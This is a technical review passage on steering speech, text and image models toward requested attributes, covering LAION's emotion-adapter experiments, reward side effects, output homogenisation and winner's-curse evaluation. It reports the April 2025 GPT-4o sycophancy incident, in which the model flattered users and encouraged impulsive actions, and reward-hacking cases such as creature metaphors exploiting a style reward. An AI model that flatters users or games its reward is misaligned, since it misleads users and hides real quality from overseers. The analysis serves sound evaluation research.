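LAION also tried two methods that leave the weights alone. Guidance makes the model predict each piece of sound twice, once with the requested emotion in the prompt and once with a neutral request. It then exaggerates the difference:

logits = neutral logits + g × (emotional logits − neutral logits)

If a sound token has a logit of 1.5 under the neutral request and 2.0 under the emotional one, a guidance strength of g = 3 raises the logit to 3.0. At that strength, Schuhmann measured a gain of only 0.025 in emotion. At a slightly lower strength, measures of delivery, such as tension or a dramatic style, rose by 0.057. Guidance nearly doubles generation time.

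Steering vectors act on the model's internal state, the list of numbers it computes at each step. LAION averaged these states for recordings with a lot of an emotion, subtracted the average for recordings with little of it, and used the result as the direction for more of the emotion. During generation, a program adds some of this difference to each state.

In the first tests, described in LAION's *What is written in the activations* (2026), even the smallest addition was half the size of the state, and it raised the word error rate from 9% to 114% without making the speech more emotional. Additions of about a tenth of the state's size worked better in later tests, but they and the adapters still changed delivery much more than emotion. Schuhmann concludes that it is easy to change the model's manner of speaking from outside, but not its expression of feeling.

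### Clips harvested by selection

During the fifth GRPO run, LAION saved the most emotional take from each group of 16, provided its word error rate was no more than 20%. This produced 204 clips with a median emotion percentile of 0.641 and a median word error rate of 4.9%. The model can therefore produce speech that is both fairly emotional and easy to understand, but Schuhmann concludes that it "does not do it on command".

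The harvest doesn't show that the model can regularly reach the levels LAION requested. A percentile of 0.641 is within the faint level, so more than half of the clips were below even the moderate level. The model also wouldn't need unusual ability to produce this result. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 16 takes is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of about 0.35, single takes would need a standard deviation of only about 0.17 for a typical winner to reach 0.64.

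The clips could still be useful for training. Schuhmann considers supervised fine-tuning on a larger set of them more promising than further changes to the reward, but LAION had not tried it when he wrote the report. The run used four GPUs for two hours and yielded about 26 usable clips per GPU-hour. Schuhmann reports about 100 per GPU-hour, but that is the hourly yield of all four GPUs together. Collecting 6,700 clips, the median number used to train each specialist adapter, would take about 260 GPU-hours.

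### Why intensity did not improve

LAION ruled out one explanation for the failure of preference training. The program chose the most intense recordings separately for each voice, so the top 1% for a very calm speaker might not have been intense at all. But in a check of about 225,000 recordings from 500 voices, the median percentile of those top recordings was 0.995 on the scale for the whole corpus, and 99.7% of them reached at least 0.90.

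Schuhmann offers three other explanations for the DPO results, none of which LAION has tested.

**The model learned to rank recordings without learning to produce the better ones.** DPO trains a model to make the better recording more likely relative to the worse one, which can happen even if both become less likely. Suppose that under the instruction "intensely angry", a model produces 40% calm takes, 59% mildly angry ones and 1% intensely angry ones. If training changes these shares to 1%, 98.1% and 0.9%, the model will rank intense takes above calm ones far more reliably but produce slightly fewer of them. LAION's training logs show a similar pattern. The implicit reward is zero when a recording's likelihood hasn't changed. Late in the run with flipped pairs, it was −1.1 for preferred recordings and −46.6 for rejected ones, so both had become less likely, the rejected ones much more so.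 To test this explanation, LAION could measure whether preference training makes new intense recordings more or less likely.

The flipped pairs contained dots instead of a sentence, but real requests always contain words. The model may therefore have learned what "intense" means only for prompts without text. The improvement in bursts fits this explanation, because burst tags look the same with or without words. Training on similar pairs with the words left in would test the explanation.

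**The flipped pairs cancelled out.** Every push towards intense speech when high intensity was requested came with an equal push away from it when low intensity was requested. This could explain why the model's overall range didn't grow. It explains the test results less well, because the test asked for high intensity, and a model that had learned to follow the instruction should have scored higher. Schuhmann suggests trying a mixture with 70% of one kind of pair and 30% of the other.

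The supervised data may also have contained too few examples of weaker emotion. More than four-fifths of the examples were intense or extreme, so the model had few examples of what a weaker adverb should change. LAION's full corpus has about 290,000 faint and 400,000 moderate recordings, enough for a balanced set, but as of 9 September nobody had trained on one. Emo-LiPO and EMORL-TTS both trained on several labelled strengths of each emotion and reported ordered levels of intensity. That makes the explanation plausible, although those projects differed from LAION's in many other ways.

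Another possibility is that emotion and quality conflict inside the model. LAION compared the direction for more emotion with the direction for higher scores on genuineness and burst naturalness. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.75 in the middle of the network and −0.95 just before the model chooses its sounds. A reward for both would then push the model in opposing directions. But the conflict isn't absolute, because genuineness rose along with emotion when LAION strengthened the specialist adapters, which had been trained on recordings that scored well on both.

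Emotion was also harder to read from the model's internal states. Small models trained on those states explained 43% of the variation in emotion scores, compared with 82% for 57 measures of voice and delivery. The speech model might represent emotion less clearly, but noisier emotion scores would also lower the percentage.

The last explanation is that the sentence being spoken affects the emotion more than the stage direction does. Schuhmann describes an experiment with 1,440 clips that varied the emotion, sentence, language, punctuation, voice and stage direction. Adding the direction changed the emotion percentile by −0.002 (95% confidence interval −0.023 to +0.020), while the choice of sentence accounted for 35% of the variation. LAION's *MOSS-8B voice-acting · prompting ablation* likewise concludes that the text is the main influence in the larger model.

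The sentences in this experiment suited their emotions, and the clips averaged 0.821 even with the emotion adapter switched off. The average was 0.349 on the standard test, where the sentences suited their emotions less well. For example, one prompt asked for relief in a line that began "November was the only month the headline appeared". The low scores on the standard test may therefore partly reflect the sentences that LAION used.

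Schuhmann thinks the emotion classifier responds to the words as well as the voice. This is plausible, since the classifier builds on a speech recogniser. But the model may also perform emotional sentences more emotionally, as a human actor would, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Listeners could help settle the question by comparing takes of the same neutral sentence generated with directions for faint and extreme emotion. Writing a more emotional line would raise the score in either case, but it would change the words as well as the delivery.

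## Changes that nobody asked for

Training can change a model's outputs in ways the reward doesn't cover. Another attribute may change along with the requested one, as when a more formal letter also becomes longer. The requested change may appear where nobody wanted it, as when a voice trained to sound sad also reads the weather forecast sadly. Outputs may also become more alike, so that ten samples offer little more choice than one. All three can happen even when the reward measures the requested attribute correctly, so a rising reward doesn't reveal them.

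### Other attributes that change

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, had language models rewrite passages from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and film synopses. They scored each text by fixed rules on four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and word count. Each score runs from 0 to 1, so every text is a point in a four-dimensional space. A request such as "make this much harder to read" specifies a movement from the source text to a target. Three measures describe how far the result misses:

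- steering error = distance between the target and the output
- miscalibration = error along the requested direction / distance requested
- orthogonality = error at right angles to the requested direction / distance the text actually moved

Suppose a passage scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and a user wants to raise difficulty to 0.7 without changing formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.7 for formality. The steering error is 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, because the change in difficulty was a quarter less than requested. Orthogonality is 0.3/0.42, or 0.71, because formality changed as much as difficulty did.

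The main test used models from 2025 or earlier, and each request changed three of the four attributes. The largest open model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median steering error of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for choosing the levels at random. Its median orthogonality of 0.72 was the lowest of any model. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but their orthogonality was hardly better.

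Orthogonality somewhat overstates side effects in this test. If a user wants a text to become longer and more formal in equal measure, and it only becomes longer, orthogonality is 0.71 even though no other attribute has changed. Because three attributes have to change at once, some of the measured error probably comes from changing them in the wrong proportions.

Other results show more directly that the models tie attributes together. When Llama 3.3 made a text harder to read, it usually made the text more formal too, even though the request hadn't mentioned formality. Its steering error was 0.40 when the user wanted both attributes to move in the same direction and 0.54 when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions. The scoring rules measure reading difficulty by the length of words and sentences and formality by the mix of parts of speech, so difficult prose doesn't have to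 be formal, although it often is.

### What prompting, selection and training achieved

Chang and colleagues tried three remedies on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. One was more detailed prompts, which reduced median miscalibration from 0.67 to as little as 0.44. But orthogonality stayed high, even when the prompt told the model to change nothing else.

Best-of-n worked better. Choosing the best of four rewrites cut the median steering error to 0.40, below the 0.43 for a single rewrite from the much stronger GPT-4.1. However, each doubling of n lowered the error by at most 0.03. This was also a best case for selection, because the program chose rewrites using the same exact measurements it later used to grade them.

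The reinforcement learning experiments used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request asked for a change in just one of them. Orthogonality therefore measures side effects without the problem of wrong mixtures. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests.

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
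| Training against miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Training against orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Training against steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training against the full steering error reduced that error by 60%, but side effects remained. According to the paper's text, orthogonality fell to 0.121, but its results table lists that figure for best-of-128 and 0.160 for the trained model.

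The base model's low orthogonality is also partly misleading, because the model returned the passage unchanged for 13% of requests, and an unchanged passage has no side effects. If those copies count as zero, its other rewrites average 0.17. Training therefore left side effects about the same while making the requested changes much larger.

The two partial rewards show why a reward needs to cover both kinds of error. Rewarding the model only for making the right amount of the requested change more than doubled the side effects. Rewarding it only for avoiding side effects almost eliminated them, but its output was then further from the requested change than an unedited copy of the passage would have been.

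Chang and colleagues also report that training made the two attributes more independent. Before training, orthogonality (lower is better) was 0.22 when a user wanted both attributes to move together and 0.33 when a user wanted them to move apart. After training, both were 0.32. The gap closed almost entirely because results for the easier requests, where both move together, got worse, so this is weak evidence that the model learned to control the attributes separately.

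Similar links between attributes occur in emotional speech. In LAION's *Sadness — conditioning guide*, an adapter for sadness also raised distress and helplessness, so the voice sounded despairing instead of melancholy. The word error rate rose from 15% to 52%. LAION's *Affection — conditioning guide* describes an adapter that mainly added emotional numbness and flattened the voice instead of making it tender. Learned scorers measured these emotions, and some of the links may arise because scorers for similar emotions, such as sadness and distress, overlap. Overlap is a less convincing explanation for the link between affection and numbness.

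### Image rewards that mark down ugliness and sadness

A reward for general quality can also work against the attribute a user requests. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Position* with deliberately unattractive images. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add qualities that people usually rate as bad, such as poor lighting or missing detail. Image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from its altered version. Given the altered caption, a reward model should score the picture that matches it higher.

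HPSv3, a reward model trained on human preferences, chose correctly only 38% of the time, worse than guessing. Its predecessor HPSv2.1 reached 57% and PickScore 85%. CLIP and BLIP, which only match images to text, reached 91% and 97%. Several of the reward models started from one of these two, so preference training probably made them weight conventional beauty more heavily than the caption.

In a narrower test, Guo and colleagues generated happy images and used an image editor to make sad, angry and fearful versions, aiming to keep everything else the same. Each model then had to pick the version that matched a prompt describing the negative emotion.

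| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, without preference training | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

A generator trained with such a reward can inherit the bias. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX.1-dev trained with HPSv2.1 and a CLIP score. In a test with 30 prompts per emotion, BLIP was used to rate how well the generated faces showed the requested emotion. DanceFlux scored higher than FLUX.1-dev on happy faces (0.61 against 0.50), but lower on angry faces (0.27 against 0.51) and sad ones (0.36 against 0.48). Including the CLIP score in the reward did not prevent this. PrefFlux, a version trained to follow complex prompts, scored close to FLUX.1-dev on anger and sadness and higher on fear, so such losses aren't inevitable.

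The same bias affects real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure and similar effects, and generated a clean picture of each scene. Even when the prompt asked for the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of about 0 to 15.

The way HPSv3's developers selected their data may be part of the cause. They used only pairs of images on which annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence. This makes the labels more reliable but removes cases where some people prefer an unusual image. Guo and colleagues argue that a single standard of beauty shouldn't override what a user explicitly requests. A developer could reasonably keep that standard as a default for prompts that leave the style open, but in these results it also overrode explicit instructions.

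Other work finds biases in both the style and the content of images. According to *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), HPSv2 favours bright light, rich detail and vivid colour, and an image editor trained with it overdid all three. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) finds that reward models give higher scores to attractive faces whatever the caption, and suggests that this bias, too, comes from preference training. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), optimising images with two common reward models turned people of varied appearance into White people, and reward optimisation also made the images more sexualised.

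### GPT-4o's flattery

A change in manner can also spread to conversations where it does harm. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and described what happened in posts on 29 April and 2 May.

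The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies. In its first post, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may approve a reply that praises a bad plan and discover the problem only weeks later.

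OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't stop the update. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But a trial that measures whether users like the replies can't reveal that the model has become sycophantic. Some expert testers did say that its manner felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, so it followed the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement.

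### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several of the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but the habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

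OpenAI then found that the mentions were concentrated among people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy replies were 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions per reply as other replies.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward for the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, that reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without those words. Creature metaphors had become an easy way to earn a reward meant for playfulness.

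OpenAI applied the reward only to training prompts that requested the Nerdy style, but as mentions increased in those outputs, they increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the Nerdy prompt. The habit spread because the model uses the same weights in both settings. A KL penalty does little to prevent this. If a word goes from appearing in one reply in 1,000 to appearing in three, and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only 0.0013 nats.

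The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as training examples. Once some rewarded outputs contained goblins, later training could teach the habit again without the original reward. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

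OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. These measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction that discouraged the creature metaphors but did not change the model's weights.

The account is convincing about where the habit began, because direct comparisons show that the reward favored it. It is less clear how much each way of spreading contributed. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to repeat the training with the reward but without reusing the outputs, and it reports no such experiment.

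### Emotion adapters that work uninvited

LAION tested whether its emotion adapters stay inactive when a prompt doesn't ask for their emotion. It compared 17 of its 40 adapters with its best general model at the time. It gave each adapter ten prompts that asked for its emotion at the intense level and ten that named no emotion.

Schuhmann describes the adapters' effect as "tinting, not control". The adapters raised the emotion percentile by 0.047 on average when the prompt asked for the emotion and by 0.033 when it didn't. The word error rate rose from 12% to 19%, and 16 of the 17 adapters made the model worse at producing the requested vocal bursts.

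Even the small difference between 0.047 and 0.033 is doubtful. The elation adapter lowered elation by 0.292 on neutral prompts, which pulls down the 0.033 average. Without that adapter, the order reverses, with averages of 0.040 with a request and 0.053 without one. For ten of the 17 adapters, the change was higher on the neutral prompts. If we treat the 17 results as independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.01 to 0.09 for requested emotion and from −0.02 to 0.09 for unrequested emotion. The test therefore provides no good evidence that the adapters respond to the request.

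Schuhmann also cautions that the 17 adapters were those the job happened to process, and that different adapters received different prompts, so their error rates aren't directly comparable. The prompts also came from three collections of recordings, not from three verified speakers as LAION's description of the adapters says, so the comparison doesn't control for who is speaking.

LAION recommends setting an adapter's strength to zero for neutral or soft requests, and suggests basing the strength on the intensity named in the prompt. This avoids the leak if the program correctly recognises when the user wants the emotion.

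### Outputs that become more alike

Preference training can also reduce variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of the loss to the people who compare outputs, because people tend to prefer text that feels familiar. They model the learned reward as

reward = true quality + α × log p₀(y | x)

where p₀ is the base model's probability for the output and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. With this reward and a KL penalty of weight β, the training target is proportional to

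p₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

Suppose a model can tell three equally good jokes, with base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α equals β, the first joke's share rises to 66%. If α is four times β, its share is 92%. This is like lowering the temperature to 1/2 or 1/5, but applied to whole outputs instead of individual tokens. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because it would reproduce the annotators' preference for familiar text more faithfully.

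Zhang and colleagues tested for this preference using 6,874 pairs of answers that annotators had rated equally correct. Annotators tended to rate the answer that was more probable under a base model as more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. The link is statistically clear, but its cause is less certain, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose may also be more probable.

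*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites more direct evidence from a study that tracked variety across training stages. Supervised fine-tuning preserved it, while DPO reduced it. After alignment, for 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions, all the answers had essentially the same meaning. Many of those questions have one right answer, so some of this agreement is desirable, and the comparison between training stages is better evidence that variety was lost.

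Besides preference training, chat formatting and repetitive training examples can make a model's outputs more alike. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the markers that structure a chat reduce the variety of open-ended answers, even at high temperatures. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites another case, in which researchers traced an open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data.

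### How alike are the outputs?

The best-known recent measurement of how similar language models' responses are comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. It measured the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the responses' meaning. The average similarity within one model's responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarities ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

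Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the sameness. Responses to unrelated requests had a similarity of only about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. They therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity remains, but much less than the original comparison implied.

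They also re-examined the best-known example, in which models write a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of responses, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In the reanalysis, the river appeared in 80.5% of responses from 15 newer models and 90.2% of those from the original study's 43 models. The weaver appeared in 13.6% and 3.3%, respectively. These figures undermine the description of two main groups but confirm that one idea dominates. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a reliable sample of human answers to compare with the models' responses. The study doesn't compare models before and after preference training, so it can't show how much of the sameness that training caused.

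### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, Verbalized Sampling, that changes only the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes instead of one, drawn from the full range of possible responses, with a probability for each. To get more unusual jokes, the user can ask that each have a probability below 0.10.

The proposed explanation is that a model trained toward typical outputs gives the most typical answer to each kind of request. It answers a request for one joke with the most familiar joke, and a request for a list of jokes with probabilities with a plausible spread. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that training models to follow instructions can leave them able to describe a range of answers that they fail to reproduce when sampled repeatedly, which supports part of this explanation.

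Zhang and colleagues found that the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary prompts on poems, stories and jokes. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety, and human ratings improved by 25.7%. When asked to name a US state with ordinary prompts, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. With the method, the probabilities the models stated were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

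The probabilities may matter less than the request for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with simply asking for all the answers to a question. After 100 answers, the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 89% of the possible answers with Llama 8B and 78% with GPT-4o, while the simpler prompt covered 92% and 93%. Listing facts is a different task from writing poems, so the result doesn't contradict the gains in creative writing, but the simpler prompt is worth trying first.

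Rewording the prompt can also help, even without asking for a list. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five alternatives to the plain request for a metaphor, including one that cast the model as a poet who avoids clichés. With the strongest versions, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a language model could classify. However, the share it couldn't classify roughly doubled, the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't check whether the metaphors were good.

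Lost variety also makes best-of-n less useful. If training reduces the spread of rewards by a third, the best of ten samples gains a third less over the average. Asking the model for a list of five varied candidates could restore some of the spread. But the model writes each item after seeing the earlier ones, so the candidates aren't independent draws, which the usual formula for the number of samples requires.

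## Checking that the result is what was asked for

Once a program has chosen a take for its high reward, that reward is no longer a reliable measure of the take's quality. It is usually too high, even if the scorer's errors average zero over all takes, because every score combines true quality with error and selection favours takes that are high in either. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

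Suppose two scorers rate five takes for sadness. Their errors are unrelated, and each scorer's errors average zero.

| Take | True sadness | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Average | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Scorer A selects take 3 and rates it 2.5 points above average, although it is really only 0.5 above. Scorer B rates the same take 0.2 above average, which is much closer. B can be wrong about any single take, so a developer should average B's scores over the winners for many prompts. That average will be about right, because B's errors didn't affect which takes won. If the developer switches to take 2 because B rates it highest, B's score for it will tend to be too high, as A's was for take 3.

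The overstatement grows with the number of samples. If true sadness and each scorer's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 10 takes scores 2.18 above average on scorer A, but its true sadness is only 1.09 above average. For the best of 100, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77.

### When a second score helps

Some judges, such as language models that sample their answers, can score the same output differently each time. For these judges, *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) proves that one fresh score of the winner removes the bias. Best-of-10 then takes ten scores to select and one to check. A developer who already has three scores per output can select with two and check with the third, repeat this with each score as the check, and average the results. This measures how well selection with two scores works, but the same scores can't give an unbiased estimate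 for selection with all three.

The proof requires the fresh score's error to be unrelated to the earlier ones. If the errors are correlated, the fresh score repeats part of the winner's original error. In a model that Shah and Li use to study this, the repeated share equals the correlation on average, so with a correlation of 0.5, one point of take 3's two-point error remains. An emotion classifier normally gives the same recording the same score every time, so scoring it again removes none of the error, and the check needs a different scorer. LAION's best of ten takes outscored a human recording in all 20 groups, but without a different scorer, a result like this can't show that the takes sound better.

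Choosing among prompts or training checkpoints creates the same bias. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a fixed set of questions. When the set had 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on it than on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

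LAION's ranking of its speech models has this weakness too. Schuhmann names the model with the highest combined score across 18 evaluations, all on the same 80 prompts, as the project's best. It scored 0.4757 and the runner-up scored 0.4744, but he says the test can't resolve differences of 0.01.

### A checking procedure

A developer who has trained a speech model to sound sadder on request, for example, should compare it with the base model on many fresh prompts that nobody has used for training, choosing a checkpoint or adjusting the reward. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in a reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

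Both models should get the same prompts, settings and random seeds. LAION did this when it tested adapter strength. It also produced the zero-strength results by switching off the adapter in the same loaded model, so only the adapter could cause differences. One seed per prompt is too few. Schuhmann reports that in an earlier LAION study, the effect of increasing an adapter's strength seemed to change in steps with a single fixed seed but was roughly linear when averaged over several seeds.

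The scorer that checks the result should have different training data, labels and underlying network from the one that supplied the reward. LAION describes its scorers for burst naturalness and genuineness as independent, but both are small networks that read the output of the same audio model, so both can miss whatever that model fails to capture. A separate scorer can change a conclusion considerably. In LAION's collection of synthetic voices, 43.4% of clips fell below the project's threshold for sounding like the intended speaker. A second speaker-recognition model, which had played no part in selecting the clips, scored 75.4% of those failures above its own threshold for a match. These figures don't show which model is right.

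The scorer used for checking can be slow because it only has to score the selected outputs. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) reports that the image scorer ImageReward takes 25 milliseconds per image, while a larger vision-language model takes almost as long as the roughly 800 milliseconds needed to generate the image. The check should cover both the requested attribute and any qualities that may have worsened during selection, such as how well an image matches its prompt.

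It also helps to score real recordings. In one LAION study, real broadcast commentary scored 1.775, the base model 1.750 and the best adapter 1.969. The base model and the real commentary scored almost the same, so the adapter's higher score is weak evidence that it sounds more real.

Scoring outputs one at a time can miss a loss of variety. Ma and colleagues selected images by a classifier's score for the requested subject. As the search grew, the selected images became more alike, because the classifier scored each one separately. A check should therefore compare several outputs for the same prompt.

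People should make the final comparison by listening to two takes of the same line in random order, without knowing which model made which, and choosing the sadder one. Also asking them which take sounds more natural can reveal damage. The order should be random because judges can favour a position. Schuhmann describes a judge that rated takes from 0 to 10 and preferred the fourth or fifth one presented in 71 of 81 rounds (88%), when chance would give about 40%. Telling the judge to use specific criteria replaced this with a slight bias toward earlier takes.

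A listening test also needs enough comparisons. If listeners choose the new model 60% of the time in 100 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. With 400, it runs from 55% to 65%. RRPO's lead over DiffRO in emotional expression was borderline even in a test with 20 listeners and 50 sentences per system.

Neutral prompts show whether the change appears without being requested, as seems to have happened with LAION's emotion adapters. The developer should measure other attributes on both neutral prompts and prompts that request the change, because a request for sadness may also change speed or clarity. Chang and colleagues' orthogonality measure does this for text.

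Finally, every difference needs an interval. The developer averages each model's takes for a prompt and subtracts one average from the other, which gives one difference d per prompt. With T prompts, an approximate 95% interval is

average of d ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of d) / √T

With 80 prompts, an average difference of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the interval runs from −0.014 to 0.074, so the model may not have improved. If each prompt had four takes and the developer wrongly treated all 320 takes as independent, the same standard deviation would give an interval from 0.008 to 0.052, and the improvement would look real. Shah and Li therefore treat each prompt as one unit, however many takes or scores it has.

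LAION calculated its intervals for adapter strength as if the 248 clips were independent, but they came from only 31 adapters, with eight clips per adapter. The intervals may therefore be too narrow for conclusions about emotion adapters in general. The effect is probably real, because 27 of the 31 adapters scored higher at double strength than at zero.

### Errors in LAION's measurements

The scores can be wrong, and Schuhmann documents several cases. The largest correction was to the emotion percentiles. LAION ranks each raw emotion score against its corpus, but a raw score of zero, meaning no measurable emotion, is common for some emotions and rare for others. A raw score of zero therefore gave a percentile of 0.822 for awe but 0.002 for affection. Intense awe begins at 0.90, so a model asked for it could come close to the target without expressing any measurable awe.

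LAION corrected each percentile p using the percentile p₀ of a raw score of zero for that emotion:

corrected percentile = max(0, (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀))

The correction lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.44 for awe but leaves it at 0.90 for affection. When LAION applied it to the same 320 clips, the number in the requested intensity band fell from 30 (9.4%) to 14 (4.4%), and the average percentile fell from 0.51 to 0.35. Schuhmann had taken similar averages from an earlier model, close to the corpus median of 0.50, as a sign that the model was receiving no instruction about emotion. The correction weakens that argument because the match with the median was partly an artifact of the uncorrected scale.

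Badly broken speech also caused errors in the emotion scores. One version of LAION's model garbled its words when prompts contained stage directions, yet it scored higher on emotion than the repaired version. Its corrected emotion percentile was 0.40, compared with 0.35, and 10.6% of its clips fell in the requested band, compared with 4.4%. A developer who looked only at emotion would therefore have chosen the broken version. Schuhmann explains that the emotion scorers can rate noise that resembles screaming as strong emotion.

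In a more extreme case, LAION changed the model's internal state to raise the quality of its speech. The resulting clips received perfect percentiles of 1.000 for genuineness and burst naturalness, but they contained more word errors than words and missed their requested length by almost 14 seconds. Their raw scores were 1.31 out of 6 and 1.97 out of 10, respectively. Schuhmann blames the percentile conversion, which LAION had based on real speech. A programming error is more likely, because ordinary clips with higher average raw scores (3.30 and 4.65) received lower percentiles, and a percentile can't fall as the raw score rises.

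Small errors in data handling also affected results. One program wrote an emotion's name with "&" where another wrote "and", so every request for jealousy scored zero. In an earlier experiment, LAION wrote sounds such as sobs in angle brackets, which the word-error program didn't recognise as cues. The program counted "sobs" as a missing word, so takes with these cues lost the comparison, and LAION wrongly concluded that the cues made speech worse.

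Consistency checks can miss errors that affect both of the quantities they compare equally. For weeks, LAION's corpus passed a test that compared each clip's duration with its number of sound frames. A decoding bug had slowed the audio to half speed, which doubled both numbers. LAION had therefore calculated its emotion scores and word error rates from slowed speech. It found the bug only by decoding the audio and comparing it with the output of a separate program.

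### Misleading training metrics

Schuhmann argues for judging a model by its outputs instead of by the numbers logged during training. Validation loss, which measures how well a model predicts recordings kept out of training, barely changed during the run that repaired the stage directions. It went from 4.6296 to 4.6264, while the word error rate on prompts with directions fell from 44.7% before the run to 9.9% after it. The loss mostly reflects how well the model predicts hundreds of frames of sound, and a few dozen extra words in the prompt hardly affect that. However, LAION first measured the loss after 89 of the 712 training steps, so it may have missed an early drop.

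A model can also have a lower validation loss without producing measurably better output. LAION trained adapters of three sizes for each of ten voices, and the largest had the lowest loss every time. But when LAION generated 1,920 new clips with each size, it found no measurable difference between the largest and the smallest in voice similarity, intelligibility or overall reward.

During preference training, LAION tracked whether the preferred recordings were becoming more or less likely. In one DPO run, this measure fell from −0.26 after 216 steps to −0.82 after 864, and the training program flagged the fall as damage. Yet LAION's scorers rated the speech from the step 864 checkpoint the best of the run. The measure didn't predict which run would do best either. The seven runs ended between −0.63 and −2.30, and the best model came from a run in the middle, at −1.00.

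Preference accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, rose from 87% to 98% in the same DPO run. But in an earlier training round, accuracy was highest where the speech was worst. In another attempt, it reached 100% after 102 of 1,194 steps. Most pairs differed mainly in length, and the model had learned to tell them apart by the number of tokens.

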